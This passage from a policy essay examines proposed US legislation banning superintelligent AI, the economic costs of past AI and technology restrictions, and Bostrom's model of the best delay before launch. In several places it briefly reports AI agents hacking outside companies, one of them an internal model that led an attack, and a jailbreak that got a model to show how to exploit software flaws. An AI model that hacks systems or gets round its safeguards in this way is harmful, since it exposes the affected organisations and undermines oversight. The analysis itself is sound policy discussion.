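Company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Sanders and Casar compare these prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other people could be banned from working in the AI industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, and the government could seize the intellectual property and assets involved. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a company could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", in which the state cancels its charter, dissolves it and permanently stops it from doing business.

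Heavy penalties are meant to deter companies that might ignore a fine because they expect to earn far more by breaking the rule. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), Katalina, a lawyer who writes about AI, compares such companies with multinationals that reduce their taxes as far as the law allows. (*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.) She argues that society can survive companies legally avoiding 80% of a tax, but might not survive their avoiding 80% of a ban on dangerous AI. Prison gives executives a stronger reason to comply because they can't pass a sentence on to shareholders.

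Dissolving a company, however, would punish people who had done nothing wrong. If Google broke the law, users of its email, maps and search would suffer along with the laboratory responsible. A prosecutor might well hesitate to ask for that, and the penalty would then deter the largest companies least. Seizing the models and data centres involved would do less damage to outsiders and be a more believable threat.

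Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. That seems a reasonable standard for an executive who ignores warnings that a model is about to escape. It would be harsh on someone who couldn't tell which models the law covered, so its fairness depends largely on the law's definitions.

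### What counts as superintelligence?

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released before they introduced the bill, gave two alternative tests for superintelligence. A system would count if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By 23 September, the sponsors were describing the first test more narrowly, in a press release that referred to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most" domains. A system that only matched people at many tasks would have met the summary's description but not the press release's.

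Neither description specifies which humans the system must exceed. Suppose a court divided mental work into 100 fields, and a model beat the average adult in 90 of them, a typical professional in 55 and the best living expert in 20. The model would exceed humans in most fields by the first two comparisons but not by the third. American judges traditionally resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so they might well choose the third, and the ban would then start later than its supporters expect.

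According to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket, an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 (2025), defined superintelligence as requiring both superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation. That would exclude a program with superhuman abilities that did nothing without step-by-step instructions. S. 2938 also set its threshold for advanced systems at 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and gave Congress the final say on any change.

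*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) groups the American bill with Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Bill in Britain. A British ban would have effects beyond the British market because Google DeepMind, a leading developer, is headquartered in London. British courts would also have to choose the comparison unless Parliament specified it.

### Banning an outcome or banning a trait

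The sponsors' second test depends on an outcome, the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Katalina argues that a rule defined this way cannot apply until the disaster has happened, when there may be nobody left to enforce it. This slightly overstates the problem, because the test concerns what a system is capable of, and a prosecutor could call expert witnesses before any harm occurred. Before training, however, those experts would have only forecasts, and even afterwards no safe experiment could settle whether a model was able to overthrow a government. Experts could also disagree, as Ajeya Cotra and Jerry Kaplan did about the risk of an AI takeover.

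Katalina would rather ban *precursors*, the measurable features that make the outcome possible. Her model is nuclear arms control. Inspectors use thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and export controls cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These figures guide inspections and exports rather than define bans, but they show what a clear line looks like. Her illustrative examples for AI are autonomous replication, acquiring resources on a large scale and systematic deception. Other laws already penalise dangerous conditions before anyone gets hurt. European data-protection law, for instance, allows regulators to fine a company for poor security even if nobody has deliberately broken in.

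The comparison has limits because inspectors can weigh plutonium, while the result of a deception test depends on who runs it, what tools the model has and whether the model is trying to hide its abilities. A precise threshold would still be fairer to developers than a vague one, because they could test their models against it themselves.

The Sanders and Casar bill also bans precursors, but defines them much more loosely. According to Schlangen, its definition covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the text names six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of the six, and the ban on deployment would include use inside a company.

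The difference between the two approaches becomes clear if we apply them to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market.

| Test | Evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds humans across most domains | Depends on which people and which domains a court chooses | Unclear |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Its agents hacked outside companies, but OpenAI shut them down | Not covered |
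| Can get round restrictions to hack into computers | Its agents took part in such an attack | Covered |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Depends on the meaning of "automate" and "greatly" | Possibly covered |

On the third test, OpenAI could reply that it had reduced the agents' safeguards for the July evaluation and that the public version refuses such requests. A court would then have to decide whether a model "displays" an ability that its safeguards normally suppress. The answer would matter most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. If a suppressed ability counts, a security researcher could be committing a crime just by having such a model on a laptop.

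Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are already using. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

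Those figures allow a rough test of the word "greatly". By those figures, the pace of progress doubled and AI explains more than half of the increase, so without AI the pace would have risen by less than 50%. AI therefore made progress at least a third faster, and at most twice as fast if none of the other changes slowed it down. A legal threshold set at a 30% speedup would cover Anthropic's models, but one set at a threefold speedup would not. A company that stayed just below the higher threshold could still build a much more capable system than any in use today.

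### The sponsors' case

Casar has partly answered this objection by treating the bill's breadth as intentional. He said in the press release that it would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. If present models are already too dangerous, a law that exempted them would fail in its purpose. Schlangen's more general complaint, that the bill bans systems for what they might do, is therefore weak, since legislators also ban private stocks of nerve agent for what they might do.

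His textual objection is harder to answer, because the precursor clause, read literally, conflicts with the other provisions. The pause would stop developers from deploying unreleased systems but leave released ones available, and the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from models. Yet the clause would make it illegal to possess those same models. The Constitution also requires a criminal law to be clear enough for people to understand what it forbids, and a phrase like "could lead to" may be too vague. Congress could fix much of this by defining each trait with a published test and giving owners of existing models time to comply.

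Sanders rejects gentler measures, saying that drivers racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes instead of easing off the accelerator. His office also argued that the big AI companies had promised to pause if their technology became hard to control and had done nothing meaningful to keep the promise. The last claim is overstated, since OpenAI had by then delayed its largest training runs, although it decided for itself when the delay would end.

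Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't take such a gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their endorsements deserve some weight because the bill threatens their employers, but they don't show whether the bill's wording would work.

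Supporters also have to deal with foreign competition. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compares this with Cold War agreements. However, the American pause would begin immediately, whether or not China had agreed to anything, which is partly why Amodei opposes a pause. Congress could make part of the pause conditional on a foreign agreement, but this would weaken the bill if its sponsors are right that the danger is immediate.

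### After the elections

Both versions were still in committee after the November elections. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original backer, wants the new Democratic majorities to take up a pause, regulation and a ban on their first day. Landes doubts that all Democrats would support 20-year prison terms, and notes that Senate procedure is an obstacle even for a majority. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. President Trump could also veto any bill that passed.

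Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might vote for it. It would avoid the dispute over what superintelligence is and target something companies already do. But according to Schlangen, the full bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so the drafters would still have to write a definition. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would stop engineers from using a coding assistant to fix a typo. If the ban covered only research without human direction, a company could comply by paying someone to approve every experiment without reading it.

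### How could campaigners win a lasting ban?

A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, so a lasting ban would need support that outlasts changes of government and the memory of any particular scare. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have suggested that accidents could create this support. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Skjelbred, summarises and criticises that argument.

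Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that ordinary safety work, which aims to prevent accidents, may backfire, because people who never see AI do serious harm are unlikely to support a ban on the research behind it. If humanity needs a ban to survive, preventing small accidents could make extinction more likely. They think it might be better to allow some accidents and use each one, or each near miss, to build support for a ban.

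Sterri and Skjelbred, of the University of Oslo, object on ethical grounds that campaigners would have to let people suffer serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might prove unnecessary. They also doubt the plan would work. After a small accident, companies can call the fault a fixable glitch, and after a very large one it may be too late to act. A useful accident may never happen if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to do otherwise.

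The July attack is a reasonable test of the disagreement. It was a warning that killed nobody, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors cited it when they announced their bill. That supports the idea that accidents can move politicians. But the attack has not produced the agreement that a ban requires. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded from the same events that known methods of control would have been enough, and Congress has not passed a ban.

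Sterri and Skjelbred argue instead that if AI replaced many workers quickly, unions could organise across borders and demand that governments freeze frontier research. Small businesses and employers' organisations might join them if automation also threatened their survival. This coalition would be far larger than the present AI safety movement, and companies would find it harder to dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. The job losses would have to be fast, because workers who lose their jobs gradually tend to blame themselves or accept small concessions.

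The paper accepts that, in the short run, campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften the effects, such as a universal basic income: "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". It treats this as less objectionable than allowing accidents, because society generally permits firms to replace workers with machines and most people have gained from automation in the long run. But firms normally automate to make something more cheaply. Encouraging job losses to make people angry is much closer to what the paper criticises in the accident strategy, and any fair account of a ban's harms would have to include the suffering used to win support for it.

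They also acknowledge that mass unemployment could give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power or increase the risk of war. The campaign would also need one group to speed up automation while another organised its victims, and it would probably collapse if the public found out. They reject slowing automation from the start because they think a ban on deployment alone would have weak support and would let companies keep building stronger systems in private, which could then all arrive at once when the ban ended.

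Another problem is that dangerous systems may exist well before AI has displaced enough workers for a labour movement to win a global ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that large job losses should come first, because investors want profits and companies must therefore keep releasing products. The July attack weakens this reply, because an internal model that OpenAI never planned to sell led the attack at a time when no labour movement was close to winning such a ban.

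American voters have shown that local economic complaints can produce restrictions. Landes reports that communities voted on about 45 ballot measures on data centres in the November elections, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. This fits the claim that people act more readily on harms they can feel than on distant risks. But limits on where a company may build a data centre don't forbid superintelligence, so a movement driven by local complaints can end up with a different policy from a ban.

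A labour-led ban might differ from the Sanders and Casar bill in much the same way. Sterri and Skjelbred imagine workers freezing AI at a level where it can't threaten more jobs, with protection from extinction as a side effect. A freeze at that level would probably forbid many useful products that are nowhere near superintelligence, and support for it could fade if employment recovered. Sterri and Skjelbred also worry that workers might come to oppose research on making AI safe, since it could lead to the systems that replace them. They hope unions would learn to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, but even specialists often can't separate the two.

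## Who has been harmed by restrictions so far?

Congress has not banned superintelligence, so any estimate of the harm from a ban is a forecast. But governments have cut off access to particular AI models, restricted sales of AI chips and, in the 1990s, limited exports of encryption software. These cases are the best evidence of who restrictions harm, though researchers have measured few of the harms well.

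### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and fewer customers had access to it. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls can apply to people inside the country because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a *deemed export*.

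CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, including ordinary users in the United States.

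The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, the same one that led it to warn that such a standard would halt all new releases. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak and used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic gave a much milder account, writing that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

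The difference matters because a working demonstration of an attack is more useful to a criminal than a list of bugs. If Anthropic's description was right, the suspension prevented very little, since an attacker could have switched to another company's model. If Amazon's researchers had found a reliable way to produce new attacks, a short suspension may have been justified. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge which was the case.

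The government relaxed the order in stages, first letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026), which put the standoff at 18 days. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

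By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic was also expanding its work with the government, which would include early access to new models, shared information on jailbreaks and resources for joint research. Fortune's headline on Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

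### What the suspension cost

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. It apologised to customers for the disruption but didn't estimate their losses or its own.

A customer's loss depends on the next best tool, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. Suppose Fable 5 saved a programmer ten hours a week compared with using no AI, and Opus 4.8 saved her eight. Over the 18-day suspension, she would have lost about five hours. Comparing Fable 5 with no AI would put the loss at about 26 hours, about five times her actual loss.

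Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software could lose more. The National Law Review warned that internal tools, sales platforms and customer services might be sending requests to the disabled models, sometimes because a system had automatically switched to Anthropic's latest model. Each company had to find those connections and redirect them. This might have taken an hour with a good engineer on duty, but a company that no longer knew how its software worked could have been offline for days.

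Foreign customers were less certain when they would regain access. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to ETV Bharat, and the Indian company TCS had agreed to give 50,000 of its employees access to Anthropic's models. Some Indian government agencies and private firms had also recently gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, so Indian security teams that used it to look for weaknesses in their own networks had to wait longer than similar American teams.

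The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the models, even if their job was to build or test them. It could also have obstructed safety work outside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Read literally, the order's ban on access by any foreign national would have stopped British officials from testing whether the repaired safeguards worked.

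Some of the harm continued after the order ended. RANE (2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned, it passed some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8. Many users had already complained that the model's safeguards were too broad, as Anthropic acknowledged in June, and the new filter blocked more requests.

The government might have gotten the filter installed with less disruption by giving Anthropic a deadline and letting the service keep running. That would have left the jailbreak usable for up to two and a half weeks. Whether that risk was acceptable depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed.

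### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Researchers know more about the effects of an earlier interruption. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and payment details. Eleven days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced an immediate, temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, according to the news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT couldn't answer Italian users without processing what they typed, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

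The Garante then listed the changes it wanted and gave OpenAI until 30 April to make them, according to its press release *ChatGPT*. The service came back on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). By then OpenAI had created a form that let all European users keep their conversations out of its training data, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports. The four-week block therefore brought a lasting benefit to people outside Italy who had lost nothing. Studies of the block's economic cost do not count this benefit.

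Because the block was sudden and affected only Italy, economists could estimate its effect using *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same period. If Italian output fell by 5% while French output rose by 1%, for example, they would attribute a fall of about 6% to the block. The method assumes that output in the two countries would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

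### What happened to programmers' output

The first estimate, in Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), was that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The paper studied over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

That figure referred only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that the public can download, and only to users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, about 2.4% of those users published a release, and the block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. The study found no significant change in their broader activity, or in any activity by users who listed no organisation.

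The two economists replaced the paper the following year with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used a larger sample and found no significant overall effect on output. But the probability that an Italian user closed an *issue* (a bug report or a request for a change) on a given day fell by about a third of its average level. Less experienced programmers briefly became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

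Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the block and four during it | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
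| Main measure of output | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of contributions each week |
| Overall effect of the block | None detected | 6.4% lower |
| Effect on less experienced users | Slightly more output for two days | About 15% lower |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to capture the effect, because people write software in cycles of design, coding and testing. This is reasonable but doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because their own weekly estimates show a fall of about 8% in the first week, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall. The measures also differ, so a programmer who cut her contributions from five to three would still count as active in the shorter study. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counting contributions, and their main pattern held. Nobody has fully reconciled the two results.

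The longer study is probably the better guide to a four-week block because it covers all four weeks, but its estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 10%. The estimate is an average over everyone in the sample, including people who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the programmers had been using it and none of them evaded the block, those users' output would have to have fallen by about 19% to produce that average. That is a large drop from losing a four-month-old chatbot, which is a reason to suspect that the true average is towards the lower end of the range.

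The harm varied with experience. The most experienced programmers lost no detectable output. Those with intermediate experience kept up their output but started using about 15% fewer new programming languages. Overall output returned to normal after the block, but there is weak evidence that beginners' output was still about 8% below its earlier level over the next four weeks. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that beginners had come to depend heavily on the tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky offer a different explanation for their own result, which is that beginners had been wasting time on wrong answers because they couldn't spot the errors. They cite a study in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong.

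These results are for the tools of early 2023, when ChatGPT could explain an error or draft a short piece of code that the user had to check and paste in. Agents in 2026 can carry out long programming tasks on their own, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Losing them for a month would probably reduce a software company's output by more than 6.4%, but nobody can work out from the Italian data how much more.

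### How Italians got round the block

Many Italians seem to have looked for a way round the block immediately. A *virtual private network* (VPN) can make a user in Italy appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google's 0-to-100 index of searches for VPNs was about 52 points higher in Italy than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from the trend elsewhere. The increase faded over the next three days. During the same week, about 9% more Italians than expected used hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

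The fading searches are consistent with people quickly finding a VPN that worked, but they don't show how many of those people then used ChatGPT. Both research teams note that evasion would make the measured losses smaller than those from a fully effective block. Evasion also undermined the purpose of this block, because anyone who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was still giving OpenAI their data.

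Many organisations forbid VPNs on their networks, so a freelance programmer at home could evade the restriction more easily than a bank employee. Programmers may also have switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available, although Bonabi and colleagues found little sign that they did. They reasoned that switching would have reduced the harm to programmers whose languages Copilot supports, but found similar effects on those who use other languages.

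### Share prices and financial analysts

Investors' reactions seem to show a much larger loss. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared 228 Italian companies with 228 others in Europe, matched by industry, size and profitability. During the block, shares in the Italian companies most exposed to AI, mainly in information and professional services, did about 9% worse than the comparison predicted. Younger and smaller companies also did about 7% worse than older and larger ones. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change.

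It's hard to believe that four weeks without ChatGPT cut a company's value by 9%. If a company worth 20 times its annual profit made no profit for four weeks, or a thirteenth of a year, its value would fall by about 0.4%. So either investors feared that Italy would restrict AI for much longer, or something unrelated was pushing the shares down. The exposed shares did not recover notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The economists suggest that investors remained nervous about regulation, but one would also expect a lasting fall if the block had not caused it.

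Even if the estimate is right, it measures a shift between companies more than a loss to the country. The researchers think that ChatGPT had been helping small, new firms catch up with established ones, and that the block protected the established firms. That would help explain why the overall market barely moved. It would also mean a restriction can harm a start-up and benefit its largest competitor without showing up in national figures.

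A comparison of financial analysts is more convincing. During the block, analysts in Italy were about 11% less likely to publish profit forecasts than analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies. Trouble at those companies can't easily explain the difference, since both groups covered them. The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also reports that forecasts became less accurate and that the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened. Ordinary investors therefore paid slightly more to trade because analysts had lost a research tool. The Garante, which acted to protect privacy, probably didn't consider this cost.

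### Controls on AI chips

American controls on chips have lasted far longer than either block. In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed weaker chips to stay within the limits, and one of these, the H20, became its main AI chip for China. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too.

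The cost to Nvidia is unusually clear because the company had to report it to investors. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips before the new rule took effect, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also wrote off $4.5 billion for chips and supplies it no longer expected to use. The loss was large, but the company's total revenue was about $44 billion that quarter and kept rising.

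Lifting the restriction did not bring the sales back. In July 2025 Nvidia said that the US government had promised to grant licences, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Even a short restriction can persuade customers to switch suppliers permanently, because a supplier that may lose its licence at any time is risky to depend on.

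The effect on Chinese developers is much harder to measure. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Yet DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, an earlier Nvidia chip for the Chinese market with slower connections to other chips. Its engineers reorganised the work so that the chips spent less time waiting for one another. The United States banned the H800 in October 2023, but DeepSeek could keep using those it had.

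Supporters of the controls can cite Liang's complaint and opponents can cite V3, but neither shows how much more DeepSeek would have achieved with unlimited chips, because nobody can observe a China without the controls. DeepSeek also published its improved methods along with the model, so they spread abroad. The controls, which were meant to hold back Chinese developers, may therefore have made training cheaper for everyone.

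Smugglers supplied some of the restricted chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's advanced chips. That equals about 3% of Nvidia's H20 sales in early 2025, but it covers only one network that the authorities caught. The controls also affected people with no interest in frontier AI. The 2023 rules covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers, so the company had to make a slower version for China.

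### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had restricted software for national security reasons long before Fable 5. Until late 1996 it regulated strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, while customers in the United States could use 128-bit keys.

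US export rules were meant to keep strong encryption from hostile governments and criminals, but they also left foreign shoppers with weak protection when they typed their card numbers into an American browser. The export version of the Netscape browser used 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message protected by it, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines. A computer that tries a billion keys a second, much faster than those of the 1990s, can test every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes but would need about 10^22 years to test every 128-bit key.

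American software companies had to maintain a separate version with weak encryption for export or sell the weak version to everybody, while foreign rivals could offer strong encryption without a licence. Estimates of lost sales deserve caution because they came largely from the industry that wanted the rules lifted. The rules also harmed individual programmers. Daniel Bernstein spent years in court over his encryption algorithm, Snuffle. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, was under criminal investigation for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

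The restriction did not keep PGP from foreigners. The program spread over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Later, because the rules did not cover printed books, its supporters published the source code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into computers. The rules may still have helped intelligence agencies, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. The agencies have kept the size of any benefit secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the harm.

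The US government lifted most of its limits on exporting strong encryption in 2000, but many web servers kept supporting the weak encryption so that old export-grade browsers could still connect. In 2015 researchers discovered an attack, called FREAK, that made modern browsers and servers use the old, weak keys. People in the United States were vulnerable too, even though the rules had always allowed them strong encryption. A restriction on a technology can shape products that stay in use long after the law has changed. The people who wrote the encryption rules could hardly have foreseen a security hole 15 years after relaxing them.

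### From a few weeks to many years

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped more than their governments had told them to. A company that lets one forbidden user through may face penalties, while the harm from turning away a lawful user falls mostly on that user. Unless a company can easily tell the two apart, it will tend to exclude both. Orders based on nationality are especially likely to have this effect on online services, because most services don't know their customers' citizenship. Governments could reduce the harm by giving companies a few days to install checks, though companies would then have to collect passports even from people using the service for routine work.

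The length of a restriction matters as much as its breadth. If GitHub contributions are a fair measure of useful work, a 6.4% fall over four weeks equals about 1.3 lost working days per Italian programmer. Over a year, the same rate would equal about 16 lost days. But there is little reason to expect the rate to stay constant. It might fall as people found substitutes, as DeepSeek's engineers did with slower chips. It might also rise as beginners missed skills they would have built on later and as companies moved their investment abroad. A four-week block is too short to show which effect is larger.

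The two blocks also took away products that people were already using, so users knew what they had lost. A pause in training new models would leave existing products alone and withhold ones that nobody has seen yet, including any that might have helped a patient get treatment sooner. A pause that every country joined would be the most complete restriction, and its harms would be the hardest to measure because economists could not compare countries with and without it, as they could with Italy and France.

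## What does delay cost?

Any estimate of the harm from delaying a technology that doesn't exist yet depends heavily on the model's assumptions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on human extinction, is the most detailed attempt. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Waiting may be sensible if it makes superintelligence safer, but people keep dying in the meantime.

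### Launching now or never

Suppose people alive today can expect another L0 years of life without superintelligence and L1 years with it, and that launching it has a probability p of killing everyone at once. Launching now raises their life expectancy if:

(1 − p) × L1 > L0

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L1, he imagines medicine that holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average. Launching then raises life expectancy if p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, making L1 60, the limit would be 33%.

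This calculation leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. It gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. It counts only people who are already alive, so the only harm it counts from extinction is the years they would lose. It also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If one person in ten got it and the others kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. If only one in a hundred got it, the limit would be about 25%.

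### What another year has to achieve

Governments are more likely to face a choice between launching now and waiting a little longer. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose p is 20%. If the launch is delayed by a year, 0.75% of people die first, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life. The expected loss is 0.75% × 80%, or 0.6% of what a safe launch would give everyone. Cutting p by one percentage point adds 1% of the same total to the expected benefit. On these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts p by more than about 0.6 percentage points, for example from 20% to below 19.4%.

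If m is the share of people who die each year, the general rule is:

Break-even cut in p = m × (1 − p) − 1/L1

The last term is a credit for the extra year people live before the gamble. The example leaves this credit out because it is only 0.07 percentage points when L1 is 1,400 years. It matters more when the health gains are small.

By this rule, the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would have to cut the risk by about 0.6 to 1.2 points, which is modest if he is right about how much researchers would learn.

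The break-even point varies widely between people. Someone in their late eighties may have a 10% chance of dying within the year, and would need the delay to cut p by about 8 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old would gain from almost any cut. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the sick to prefer an earlier launch, along with people whose present lives are poor or miserable, since they have less to lose. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would then wait less. He rejects the opposing view that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour a longer wait for the sake of the young. He argues that people may see little value in extra years now mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

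### How long would Bostrom wait?

To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. If p0 is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls, the best waiting time is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

Here m0 is the annual death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m1 is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the expression comes to 1.07. The best delay is then about eight months. If the starting risk is 50% instead, the best delay is 9.4 years.

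Delays are longest when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. If it falls very quickly, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it barely falls, waiting achieves little. Faster safety research therefore doesn't always mean a longer wait.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. *Discounting* makes each future year count 3% less than the one before. He also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and that people value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth, which makes them more reluctant to gamble. The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and each column adds one refinement to the column before it.

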